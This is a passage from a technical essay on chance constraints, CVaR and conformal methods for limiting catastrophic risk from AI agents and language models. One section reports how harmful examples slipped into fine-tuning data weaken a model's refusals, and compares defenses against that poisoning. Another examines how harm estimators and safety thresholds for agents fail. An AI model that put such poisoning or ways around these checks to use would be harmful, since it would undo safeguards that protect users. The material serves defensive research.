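To see why it works, consider a small increase in a. The first term rises at rate 1 and the second falls at rate P(Z > a)/ε. The two balance when P(Z > a) = ε, which makes a the value at risk. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst ε share exceeds a, and adding a gives the average of that share. (If many runs have exactly the same loss, the worst ε share includes only as many of them as it needs.)

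If the loss is a convex function of the settings, the formula is convex in the settings and a together, so an optimizer can search for both at the same time. With sampled cases and linear losses, the problem becomes a linear program with one extra variable per sample. VaR calculated from samples, by contrast, can have many local minima where a search gets stuck.

CVaR limits are also easier to divide among tasks than VaR limits. Suppose each of two independent tasks has a 0.8% chance of a loss of 100 and otherwise no loss. At ε = 1%, the VaR of each task is 0, but the VaR of the two together is 100, because there is a 1.6% chance that at least one fails. This is the same paradox as with the two skiers. The CVaR is 80 for each task and about 101 for both. The CVaR of a total never exceeds the sum of the separate CVaRs, so if an operator divides a CVaR budget among tasks and each task stays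 within its share, the total stays within the budget.

### From a ramp to CVaR

Nemirovski and Shapiro reach the same condition by a different route, which is closer to what training programs use. They replace the yes-or-no count with a ramp, max(1 + βZ, 0), where β is any positive number. The ramp is at least 1 whenever Z is positive and is never negative, so its average is at least the probability of a violation:

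P(Z > 0) ≤ E[max(1 + βZ, 0)].

If the average ramp is at most ε for some β, the chance constraint holds. Dividing that condition by βε and rearranging gives

−1/β + (1/ε) E[max(Z + 1/β, 0)] ≤ 0.

The left side is Rockafellar and Uryasev's expression with *a* set to −1/β. CVaR is the minimum of that expression over all *a*, so it can't be higher than the left side. Fixing β before training therefore enforces a limit at least as strict as CVaR ≤ 0, and much stricter if β is badly chosen. The best β is 1 divided by how far VaR is below zero.

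No other convex curve gives a tighter bound than the ramp. Any convex curve that rises through 1 at Z = 0 lies on or above its tangent line there. If the curve is also never negative, it lies on or above the ramp with the same slope.

One can also use the exponential exp(βZ), which lies above the ramp everywhere. The condition E[exp(βZ)] ≤ ε is equivalent to

(1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)] ≤ −(1/β) ln(1/ε).

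The left side is called the entropic risk. *A Sigmoidal Approximation for Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Programs* (2020) explains that choosing the best β turns this condition into a limit on entropic value at risk, which is never lower than CVaR. When Z is a sum of independent terms, the average of its exponential is the product of the averages of the terms' exponentials. Nemirovski and Shapiro use this to derive the Bernstein approximation, a bound that needs no sampling and remains practical when ε is very small.

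### Two policies with the same failure rate

Let ε be 1%. Two policies each exceed the limit in 0.5% of cases and stay 0.1 below it in the rest, but one exceeds it by 0.05 and the other by 100.

| | Breaches by 0.05 | Breaches by 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of a breach | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| VaR | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| CVaR | −0.025 | 49.95 |
| Average ramp, β = 10 | 0.75% | 500.5% |
| Lowest average exponential, any β | 5.5% | 100% |

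Both policies meet the chance constraint. Half of the worst 1% of cases are breaches and half are ordinary cases, so CVaR is (0.05 − 0.1)/2 = −0.025 for the policy with small breaches and (100 − 0.1)/2 = 49.95 for the policy with large ones. A CVaR limit of zero therefore allows the first policy and rules out the second. With ordinary cases at −0.1, it would allow breaches of up to 0.1.

The ramp gives the same verdicts at β = 10, but it accepts the first policy only if β is between about 9.98 and 20. A lower β also penalizes the ordinary cases for being too close to the limit, and a higher β exaggerates the breaches. The exponential rejects both policies at every β, although both are within the 1% limit.

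Whether the extra strictness is worthwhile depends on what Z measures. If a breach of 100 is two thousand times as bad as one of 0.05, it is useful to the operator that CVaR distinguishes them. If Z is a rough score whose large values mean little, CVaR rejects a permissible policy because of how the score is scaled.

### How much reward the stricter condition costs

*Event Constrained Programming* (2025) warns that CVaR is often too conservative in practice. *The Scaling Behaviors in Achieving High Reliability via Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Deo and Murthy, 2025) analyzes how this conservatism changes as ε shrinks, for problems such as deciding how much capacity to build for uncertain demand. If extreme demands are very rare, the extra cost of using CVaR becomes negligible compared with the total. If the distribution has a heavy tail, so that extreme demands are fairly common, CVaR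 multiplies the cost by a constant factor.

For example, if demand exceeds x with probability e^(−x), a chance constraint with ε = 1% requires a capacity of 4.6 and a CVaR constraint requires 5.6, which is 22% more. With ε = one in a million, the figures are 13.8 and 14.8, a difference of 7%. If demand instead exceeds x with probability 1/x², CVaR requires twice the capacity of the chance constraint at every ε, which makes the probability of a shortage a quarter of what the operator permits.

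Operators can recover some of the loss by tuning. Nemirovski and Shapiro tested their exponential bound on a portfolio of 64 risky assets and cash, maximizing the profit it would reach with at least 95% probability. The bound guaranteed a profit of 5.9%, but the portfolio fell short of that in only 0.2% of simulations, when 5% was permitted. They then tuned the bound by solving the problem as if the limit were 30%. This raised the profit to 6.9%, with a shortfall in 4.3% of 10,000 simulations. No portfolio could have done better than about 8%. Tuning replaces the mathematical guarantee with a measurement, so it works only if ε is large enough to measure.

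### Losses without near misses

CVaR adds nothing if the loss is purely yes-or-no. Suppose a lost record counts as 1 and no loss as 0, and let P be the probability of a loss. If P is below ε, the worst ε share of runs contains all the losses, which make up P/ε of it. If P is above ε, the worst share consists entirely of losses. So

CVaR = min(1, P/ε).

With ε at 0.1%, plan B's risk of 0.05% gives a CVaR of 0.5, and plan A's risk of 2% gives a CVaR of 1. Requiring a CVaR of at most 0.5 is equivalent to limiting P to half of ε. When P is above ε, CVaR stays at 1 however risky the plan is, so a training program again gets no gradient for reducing the risk of the most dangerous plans.

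CVaR helps only if the operator measures how close each run came to the forbidden event. For the file store, a record counts as lost if the company can't restore it within 24 hours, so Z could be the restoration time of the slowest protected record, minus 24 hours. A run scores −20 if that record would take 4 hours to restore, and −1 if it would take 23. Training can then use near misses, which are much more common than losses.

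But a permanently lost record has an infinite restoration time. Any chance of such a loss would make CVaR infinite, so the company needs a cap. If it counts a permanent loss as 720 hours over the limit and every other run scores −20, then CVaR is at most zero only if losses make up no more than 20/740, or 2.7%, of the worst ε share. For ε = 0.1%, this limits the probability of a loss to about one in 37,000. Lowering the cap to 20 hours would raise that limit to one in 2,000, almost twenty times as high.

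### Too few bad cases

A sampled CVaR is only an estimate. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), a survey of chance-constrained methods, notes that it may not be a safe substitute for the chance constraint. In the example above, a sample of 200 cases has a 37% chance of containing no breach of 100. The sampled CVaR would then be −0.1 instead of 49.95, and the policy would appear safe.

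When ε is at most 1/N for N samples, the sampled CVaR is the worst loss in the sample. Requiring it to be at most zero then means requiring the policy to succeed in every sampled scenario. The operator needs the scenario bounds to know what this guarantees.

Deo and Murthy describe the same barrier for designers, who can't use N samples to identify a decision whose probability of failure is below 1/N without making assumptions about the distribution. In their transportation example with 1,000 samples, decisions based directly on the data missed the target for every ε below 1%. They propose solving the problem for larger values of ε, for which there are enough data, and extending the trend in the solutions to smaller values. This works if the tail of the distribution keeps the same shape beyond the data. Electricity demand may meet that condition, but the harm caused by an agent probably won't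 if the agent finds a new way to destroy records.

### Training agents to avoid the worst cases

*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents reinforcement learning methods that maximize performance while limiting either the CVaR of a run's total cost or the probability that this cost is too high. The methods use a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable penalty that planners also use for many-step problems. With Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the program can learn the threshold a along with the policy and the penalty.

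The formula divides by ε, which causes a problem when the limit is small. If ε is 0.1%, the worst 0.1% of a batch of 1,000 runs is a single run, and the program multiplies that run's excess by 1,000. The next batch has a different worst run, which may push the policy in another direction.

Entropic risk uses every run, but it has numerical problems of its own. With β = 10, an excess of 100 becomes e^1000, which is too large for a computer's standard number format. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* (Granados and Pacheco, 2026) reports that high-variance, unstable updates had limited earlier methods of this type to simple tasks. Its method avoids calculating the exponential values explicitly, and agents trained with it reliably learned to avoid risk in simulated robot tasks with added hazards.

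Developers of language models have used the same mathematics for other purposes. *RiskPO* (2025) applies risk measures to training on problems whose answers a program can check. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an exponential objective that gives extra weight to the best answers, so that the model keeps exploring unusual solutions. Setting the objective's parameter β to a negative value would give extra weight to the worst answers instead.

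*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses harmful answers. An earlier method, RA-RLHF, samples several answers to each prompt and trains the model mainly on those with the lowest scores. It needs a separate model for each tail size, meaning the share of answers that count as the worst. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes the tail size as an input, so a user can ask for more or less caution without retraining. A second, smaller network learns the threshold a for each prompt and tail size.

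They trained a very small model (70 million parameters) on tails of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, then tested it on tail sizes in between. The table gives its average scores in the worst 20% and worst 80% of answers for two tasks, giving harmless answers and writing positive film reviews. Higher scores are better.

| Training | Harmlessness, worst 20% | Harmlessness, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
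| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| RA-RLHF, worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| RA-RLHF, worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable tail | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

Training on nearly the whole distribution left the worst reviews with lower scores than the untrained model's worst reviews, although scores varied by about 0.2 between training runs. For harmlessness, concentrating on the worst 10% helped even in the worst 80%, so caution involved no trade-off there. Writing the desired tail size into the untrained model's prompt had a much smaller effect, raising harmlessness in the worst 20% to only 0.98.

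These results are far from a limit of 0.1%, since the smallest tail in training was 10%, a hundred times larger. CVaR was part of the objective, so nothing required it to stay below a fixed value. Liu and colleagues also calculate it separately for each prompt and then average over prompts, so good answers to most prompts can offset very bad answers to a few dangerous ones.

Chittepu and colleagues constrain the whole distribution of harm scores. They aim for the new model's harm to be no higher than a reference model's at any quantile, such as the median or the 99th percentile. If this holds, the new model's CVaR is no higher either, for any ε. They also let the developer give more weight to the upper quantiles. In their tests, the method made answers less harmful than Safe RLHF did, including on a set of harmful requests from outside the training data, and answers remained about as helpful.

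The constraint used in training is weaker than this ideal. It requires the improvements, summed over all quantiles, to reach a minimum, but ignores quantiles that get worse. A model that lowered harm by 1 in 99% of cases and raised it by 1,000 in the worst 1% would satisfy a required improvement of 0.5.

### Chance-constrained fine-tuning

Developers often train a finished model further on a new task, which is called fine-tuning. This can weaken its refusals and other safe behavior, especially if somebody has slipped harmful examples into the training data. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, address this with a chance constraint. They take 5,000 pairs of a prompt and a safe answer, and measure how much less likely the model has become to give each safe answer. For pair i, the degradation Δᵢ is the fall in the natural logarithm of that answer's probability since the start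 of fine-tuning. The constraint is

the share of pairs with Δᵢ > τ must be at most ε.

They set τ = 0.1 and ε = 5%, so the probability of the safe answer may fall by more than about 10% for at most one pair in twenty. To get a usable gradient, they replace the count with the ramp and require

g = the average of max(1 + β(Δᵢ − τ), 0), minus ε, to be at most 0.

The main experiments use β = 10, which simplifies the ramp to max(10Δᵢ, 0), because 10 × 0.1 cancels the 1. The average degradation must then be at most 0.005, with improvements counted as zero. This makes the chance constraint a tight limit on average degradation, which differs from an ordinary average limit only in that gains on some pairs can't offset losses on others. Meeting this limit guarantees that at most 5% of pairs have a degradation above 0.1, because a larger share would push the average above 0.005.

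At each training step, the program calculates the gradient of the task loss, ∇L, and the gradient of the constraint, ∇g. It would normally move the parameters in the direction −∇L. It keeps this direction if

∇g · (−∇L) ≤ −κg,

where κ is a positive constant and the dot product on the left is the rate at which g would rise. Otherwise it moves in the direction −∇L − λ∇g, with

λ = (κg − ∇g · ∇L) / ‖∇g‖².

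This is the smallest change that satisfies the condition. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1 divided by the step size so that, to a first approximation, one step can raise g to zero but no higher. Unlike a fixed penalty, λ needs no tuning, and it is zero whenever the task update already satisfies the condition. Each step takes about twice as long as in ordinary fine-tuning.

The guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient. In the experiments, the program estimated both from ten safety pairs at a time, and ε = 5% allows only half a violation per ten pairs. It also used AdamW, an optimizer that rescales the step for each parameter. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a safety margin to g to allow for sampling error. They don't report the final share of the 5,000 pairs that exceeded τ, so their results don't show whether the models met the 5% limit.

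### Results on poisoned training data

The experiments used three open-weight models, Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each one on the safe answers to produce an aligned reference model. They then fine-tuned this model on 1,000 examples, half of them harmful, for one of three tasks: judging whether a sentence is positive (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) or solving school math problems (GSM8K). They gave the fine-tuned model 700 new harmful prompts and used a classifier to decide which responses were harmful.

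They compared their method with seven defenses. The table shows the results for Qwen-3.5-4B, averaged over three training runs for each method.

| Method | What it does | SST-2: harmful | SST-2: accuracy | GSM8K: harmful | GSM8K: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aligned model | Not yet fine-tuned | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defense | Ordinary fine-tuning | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
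| Vaccine | Disturbs internal representations during alignment | 68.8% | 96.3% | 69.7% | 37.8% |
| Booster | Simulates harmful training steps during alignment | 66.5% | 94.3% | 71.5% | 42.7% |
| Lisa | Alternates task and safety training | 48.9% | 96.8% | 53.2% | 29.0% |
| SaLoRA | Removes a safety-related direction from each update | 54.0% | 97.5% | 65.6% | 65.5% |
| SafeLoRA | Corrects the finished update afterwards | 36.3% | 95.2% | 35.8% | 13.5% |
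| SafeGrad | Removes conflicts between task and safety gradients | 44.5% | 96.7% | 49.5% | 54.2% |
| AsFT | Penalizes updates that leave the alignment direction | 37.1% | 95.2% | 34.8% | 13.8% |
| Chance constraint | Corrects each step as above | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

On SST-2, the chance constraint kept harmful responses at about the aligned model's rate and lowered accuracy by less than two points compared with no defense. When the harmful share of the training data increased from 5% to 50%, the rate of harmful responses rose only from 31.1% to 34.0%, compared with 42.5% to 54.6% without a defense. On math, the method was about twice as accurate as SafeLoRA and AsFT, the only other methods that kept harm this low. But it was far less accurate than undefended fine-tuning, and no better than the original model, which solved 28% of the problems before alignment.

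The pattern for harm was the same in the other models.

| Model | Original | Aligned | No defense, three tasks | Chance constraint, three tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 43.0% | 35.0% | 54.5–63.7% | 34.0–36.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 43.4% | 54.6% | 67.0–68.1% | 53.6–54.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% | 78.6% | 89.4–91.5% | 77.6–79.4% |

The constraint limits degradation relative to the reference model, so a harmful reference stays harmful. According to this classifier, the alignment stage made two of the three models worse, and the chance constraint then preserved the damage. Even for the best model, a third of the responses to harmful prompts were harmful. The 5% limit applied to the share of safe answers that became noticeably less likely, not to the share of responses that were harmful.

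Changing ε therefore had little effect on harm. For Qwen-3.5-4B and SST-2, ε values of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% gave harmful response rates of 31.3%, 32.0%, 30.0% and 31.4%, respectively.

Using a safer reference model made little difference to the final rate of harmful responses. Another defense, Antibody, produced an aligned version of Qwen-3.5-4B with only 20.4% harmful responses. When Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned that version under their constraint, the rate rose to between 34.7% and 37.8%, about the same as with the ordinary reference. They suggest that the probabilities of the safe answers don't capture all of Antibody's improvements, and that the new reference probably needed a smaller τ.

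One proposal is to replace the fixed safe answers with a score for the model's own responses. For the file-cleaning agent, training would measure restoration times after the agent's own runs instead of checking whether it still assigns a high probability to approved examples. The constraint would then apply to what the agent does, but each training step would need enough complete runs to include some near misses.

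## Calibrating the estimates of harm

Even after training has made an agent safer, it needs a harm estimator to judge the probability that a particular plan will cause a catastrophe. The estimator may be a classifier, a language model that reads the plan and gives a number, or a simulator that runs the plan many times. The agent rejects every plan whose estimated risk is above the limit, ε, so even a perfect planner can exceed the limit if the estimates are too low.

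Many errors in estimating a plan's risk don't change the agent's decision. If the limit ε is 0.1%, the agent rejects a plan whether its estimated risk is 30% or 60%. Mistaking 0.5% for 0.05% is much more serious, because the agent may then run a plan it should have rejected. Even that error does no damage if the agent would never have chosen the plan.

Expected calibration error, the usual summary of an estimator's quality, can miss large relative errors in small probabilities. It sorts predictions into bins by stated probability, measures the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps. *CorrectGuard* (2026), which tests models that predict whether a safety filter has judged correctly, uses ten bins of equal width. For a harm estimator, the first of these bins would hold every estimate from 0 to 10%. An estimator that rated every plan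 at 0.01% when the true risk was 1% would have a calibration error of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the agent's risk would be ten times a limit of 0.1%.

### Average, group-wise and per-case calibration

Plan B's 0.05% risk comes entirely from the one store in a hundred with a faulty index. An estimator that gives 0.05% for every store is calibrated on average. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, points out that a predictor can ignore its input, always output the overall rate and still be perfectly calibrated. The agent can't use such an estimator to identify which stores to leave alone.

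Group-wise calibration requires predictions to match observed frequencies within each group on a list. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a strong version, multicalibration, which covers a large collection of overlapping groups. The estimator above fails this test, but only if someone thought to include "stores with a faulty index" on the list.

Per-case calibration means that the estimated probability of harm equals the true probability for this plan in this store, given everything the agent can observe. A chance constraint would ideally use estimates calibrated this way, but we can't confirm the calibration from ordinary data because each case happens only once.

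For a safety limit, the most important groups are those defined by the action the agent chooses. If an agent archives files in 95% of runs at no risk and deletes them in the other 5% at a 2% risk, its average risk is 0.1%, one-twentieth of the risk of each deletion. In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical policy that is safe for patients overall but not for those it sends to surgery. They require the guarantee to hold separately for each action, among the cases where the policy chooses it.

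This is harder than calibrating on a fixed list of groups, because the groups depend on the estimates. If the company corrects the estimate for deletions, the agent deletes files in different stores, and the estimate then has to be accurate for those stores. Zhu and colleagues solve this problem for a short list of possible actions. An agent that can write any command has no such list, although an operator could group commands by type.

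### Good on average, wrong for the chosen plan

Suppose 100 of 10,000 plans have a 50% chance of causing harm and the rest are harmless. The estimator catches all but one of the dangerous plans. If the agent picks at random among the 9,901 plans marked safe, the probability of harm is 0.5/9,901, or about 0.005%, a twentieth of a 0.1% limit. But if the missed plan has the highest reward, an agent that maximizes reward picks it, and the probability of harm is 50%.

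In this example, the estimator would be perfectly calibrated on average if it gave 0.005% for every plan it marked safe, but the agent also uses the reward to choose a plan. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* explains that acting on calibrated predictions is optimal only among policies that use no other information about the case. If reward and danger were unrelated, the plan with the highest reward would be the missed dangerous one only once in 9,901 times, and the average would be a fair estimate of its risk. In practice they are often related. For example, skipping a backup check saves time but adds risk.

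Searching more plans can increase the agent's risk. Suppose every dangerous plan scores higher than every harmless one and has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the estimator independently misses each dangerous plan with a probability of 1%. With 100 dangerous plans, there is a 63% chance that the estimator misses at least one, so the agent's risk is 32%. With 1,000 dangerous plans among 100,000, it almost certainly misses at least one, and the risk is 50%. The risk of a randomly picked plan is about 0.005% in both cases. An agent that considers more plans therefore needs a better estimator to stay equally safe.

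This problem is closely related to what decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen. If the options are equally good and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the average shortfall is 0.85 with three options and about 2 with 30. The shortfall shrinks when one option is clearly better, but more slowly than the paper first reported. For options one standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the figure from 0.22 to 0.54.

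A limit on risk produces the same effect. Suppose every plan has a true risk of 0.2%, twice the limit of 0.1%, and the agent estimates each plan's risk by simulating it 1,000 times and counting the losses. These estimates are unbiased, but about 41% of the plans will have at most one loss and pass, even though all of them are too dangerous.

Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian methods, which move each estimate toward what is typical for similar options. If most plans are known to have a risk near 0.2%, a single simulation with no losses would lower the estimate for a plan only slightly. The correction is only as good as that prior knowledge, and Bayesian bounds on harm have the same weakness. A simpler remedy, which also applies to reused scenarios, is to run a fresh test of the chosen plan, though this fails if the agent keeps trying other plans until one passes.

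Certified thresholds have the same problem. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that decides how much checking each of an agent's tool calls needs. The software can certify a threshold below which calls may run unchecked, but the certificate covers all the calls below the threshold as a group. If another rule then selects some of those calls, the selected ones may be more dangerous than the group as a whole. Zhang and colleagues therefore calibrate on the calls that the complete policy would run unchecked. They take only one call from each recorded run, because calls within a run depend on one another.

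This calibration requires a lot of data. In their simulation, harm per call ranged from 0 to 1. With 40,000 calibration runs and δ = 10%, the strictest limit on average harm they could certify was 0.014, although the true average was 0.0035. Most of the difference came from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of n cases can stray from the true average. Its margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, however rare the harm is. To certify a limit of 0.001 this way, they would need more than 2.6 million calls, all of them harmless.

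### How well calibrated existing estimators are

Agents tend to be overconfident about their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel et al., 2026) found that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Telling the agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks, with calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.66. These studies measured task success rather than harm, and newer models may be better calibrated, but the results are a reason to check an agent's ratings of the safety of its own plans.

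The calibration of separate safety classifiers can vary with the kind of input. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators. Llama-3.1-8B had a calibration error of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on the benign items it wrongly flagged. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest overall calibration error, 0.127, but missed the most harm, so a company that chose its moderator by average calibration would have picked the worst one for enforcing a limit. The best estimator in *CorrectGuard* still had an error of 0.206 on kinds of data absent from training.

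*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) argues that calibration methods designed for single answers can't handle the errors that build up over multi-step tasks. It instead trains a simple model on features of the agent's whole run, which improved calibration across eight benchmarks.

Designers can often repair calibration by measuring how often harm followed each raw score and replacing the score with that frequency. This can improve calibration much more than it reduces harm. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, it cut calibration error by 94.5%. But the Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, fell by only 9.3%, because the new scores were hardly better at separating failures from successes. The share of runs with a seriously harmful action fell from 8.2% to 7.0%.

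### Conformal risk control

An operator can use the estimates only to rank plans, without trusting them as probabilities, and use data to set the cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a method for this with a guarantee on the average loss.

Let the agent propose one plan for each store, and let software run the plan only if its estimated risk is below the cutoff. The operator tries out the proposals on copies of n stores and records the loss in each, which can be at most B. The operator then picks the highest cutoff for which

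(total loss on the n stores + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

The extra B counts the next store as having the worst possible loss. If the next store comes from the same distribution as the n calibration stores, its expected loss is at most ε. The proof uses the fact that the next store is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 stores, as in the scenario approach. If the loss is 1 when a record is lost and 0 otherwise, this bound is a chance constraint.

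With ε at 0.1%, the operator needs 999 stores if the chosen cutoff would have caused no losses, and 1,999 if it would have caused one. The scenario approach needed 13,809 stores for a rule with one setting. Conformal risk control needs fewer because its guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. With 999 stores and no losses, there can be a 37% chance (0.999^999) that the true risk at the chosen cutoff is above 0.1%. Other draws give cutoffs that are safer than necessary, which keeps the average risk within the limit.

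Angelopoulos and colleagues observed this spread when they calibrated a model that outlines polyps in medical images to miss at most 10% of each polyp's pixels on average. They randomly divided the data 1,000 times, each time using 1,000 images for calibration and 781 for testing. Across these divisions, the model missed 9.87% on average, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The measured rate must therefore have exceeded 10% in many divisions, although part of the spread comes from testing on only 781 images.

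The method also requires that a stricter cutoff never increase the loss in any store. This holds if the software can only run a plan or stop it, but fails if the agent picks the best-paying plan that passes, because a stricter cutoff might make it switch from a harmless plan rated 0.08% to a harmful one rated 0.04%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without this condition, the expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. They suggest counting, for each cutoff, the worst loss at that cutoff or any stricter one, which restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the condition with stability, meaning that leaving out one calibration case barely changes the chosen setting.

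### Conformal Policy Control

Companies usually have an old policy with an acceptable record and a new one that earns more but is untested. If they estimate the risk of many compromises between the two and deploy the one closest to the new policy that looks safe, they may pick one whose risk they underestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by including the choice of compromise in the calibration.

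The method uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the new policy takes an action divided by the probability that the old one does. It caps this ratio at a number c, so that no action's probability may exceed c times its probability under the old policy, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. Here is an example with three actions and c = 5:

| | Archive | Check backup, then delete | Delete at once |
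| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old policy | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| New policy | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.11 | 4.4 | 50 |
| After the cap | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| After rescaling | 18.2% | 72.7% | 9.1% |

If deleting at once destroys a protected record 1% of the time and the other actions never do, the old policy has a 0.01% risk of destroying one, the new policy 0.5% and the capped policy 0.09%. The capped policy meets a 0.1% limit and still uses the new policy's preference for checked deletions.

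The operator doesn't need to know which action is dangerous. To find c, the operator weights each record of the old policy's actions and losses by how much more or less often the capped policy would take that action. Immediate deletions make up 1% of the old policy's actions and 9.1% of the capped policy's, so each one counts 9.1 times. As in conformal risk control, the operator adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss, here with the largest weight any action could have. The operator then raises c from a very low value, at which the capped policy matches the old one, and stops before the weighted average loss exceeds ε.

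At run time, the program uses rejection sampling to choose actions with the right probabilities. It draws an action from the new policy and accepts it if its ratio is below c. Otherwise, it accepts the action with probability c divided by the ratio. It therefore accepts one in ten of the immediate deletions it draws. After a rejection, it draws again. Rejection sampling requires no retraining, so the operator can use the same two policies with a different ε.

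The weights increase the number of records needed to meet a strict limit. With a largest weight of 9.1 and ε at 0.1%, the operator needs about 9,100 records, even if none of them contains a loss, because with fewer the imaginary case alone would use up the whole limit.

#### The experiments

Prinster and colleagues first tested the calibration method by itself, in a version for losses that can rise as the setting gets stricter. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered medical questions, another model split the answers into separate claims, and a cutoff removed claims with low confidence scores. The loss was the share of the remaining claims that were false. For each of 20 limits from 0.5% to 10%, the average share of false claims was at or below the limit. The method kept at least as many true claims as two alternatives, and often many more.

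The second experiment used the full method with a limit of 20%. A program chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and medical spending. It favored records for which its predictions were uncertain, and Prinster and colleagues had set up the task so that these were often forbidden. The method kept violations at the limit while the program's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than those of a program without a limit.

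In the third, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 symbols in an artificial version of protein design. With no limit, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept the rate of infeasible proposals under control for a range of limits. With limits above 60%, the model found slightly better sequences than with no limit, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. In an additional test with a limit of 40%, a standard optimization method exceeded the limit at all three settings tried. With the cap, it stayed well below the limit and did about as well or better on the task.

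An infeasible protein results in one failed experiment, so limits of 20% to 60% make sense for proteins. Only the first experiment came near the limits that an operator would set for destroying records, and it controlled claims in a text instead of an agent's actions.

#### The assumptions

The old policy's true risk must already be at most ε. The company can use any policy with an acceptable record, but it needs separate evidence for that record. The loss must have an upper limit. The situations in which the agent acts must also come from the same distribution as before, so that only the policy changes. If customers start sending the agent a new type of store, the company has to recalibrate.

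The program also has to compute the probability of each action under both policies. For text generated by a language model, it can do this if the operator has access to the model's output probabilities. When an action is a whole run, the ratio of the two probabilities is the product of the ratios at every step. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 steps, the ratio for that run is about a million. The method may therefore allow only small departures from the old policy on long tasks.

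There is also an extra term in the guarantee:

expected loss ≤ ε + max(ε, B − ε) × s,

where s is the average relative change in c when one calibration case replaces another. With ε at 0.1%, B = 1 and s at 1%, the bound is 1.1%, eleven times the intended limit. The extra term is minor at the limits of 20% or more in the experiments, but at 0.1% it matters more than ε itself. The proof also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

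Even when every assumption holds, the bound applies to the average risk across situations, so the risk may still be much higher in stores with a faulty index. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is suited to deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, and is less informative about a single action in a single context.

The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, although a company normally calibrates once and uses the result for months. Seldonian algorithms, by contrast, return a policy only if it meets its limit with probability at least 1 − δ. This protects the company against an unlucky calibration set but usually requires more caution. It doesn't help the owners of the faulty stores unless the company sets a separate limit for them.

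### Testing one request at a time

A language model normally chooses its words at random, so it can give different answers to the same question. This makes it possible to measure the probability of a bad answer for a single case. Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, generates answers to one question repeatedly and has an automatic verifier mark each as valid or invalid. After n answers, the margin of error is

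r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n) ).

If the observed share of invalid answers plus r is at most ε, the program classifies the question as feasible and returns the next answer it generates. If the share minus r is above ε, it classifies the question as infeasible and returns nothing. It also returns nothing if it reaches the maximum number of answers without a decision. The margin r holds for all values of n at once, so stopping early doesn't invalidate the result.

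Mohandas argues that confidence scores can't do this job, using the example of a model that gives an invalid answer 10% of the time and assigns the same confidence to every answer. A cutoff on confidence can't separate the valid answers from the invalid ones, so it accepts all of them or none. If it accepts them all, 10% are invalid, which breaks any limit below 10% even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. But calibrated scores would all be 90%, so an operator with a 1% limit would set the cutoff at 99% and reject every answer. Calibrated scores are therefore enough to keep the limit in this example, although the model answers no questions.

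In the experiment, Llama-3.3-70B answered short factual questions with ε = 40%, δ = 5% and at most 40 attempts per question. Under the formula, certifying a question takes at least 17 answers, if all are valid, and rejecting it takes at least 7, if all are invalid. The last column below gives the smallest average number of answers per question that these minimums allow.

| Questions | Feasible | Infeasible | Average attempts reported | Minimum under the formula |
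| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 9.3 | 17 |
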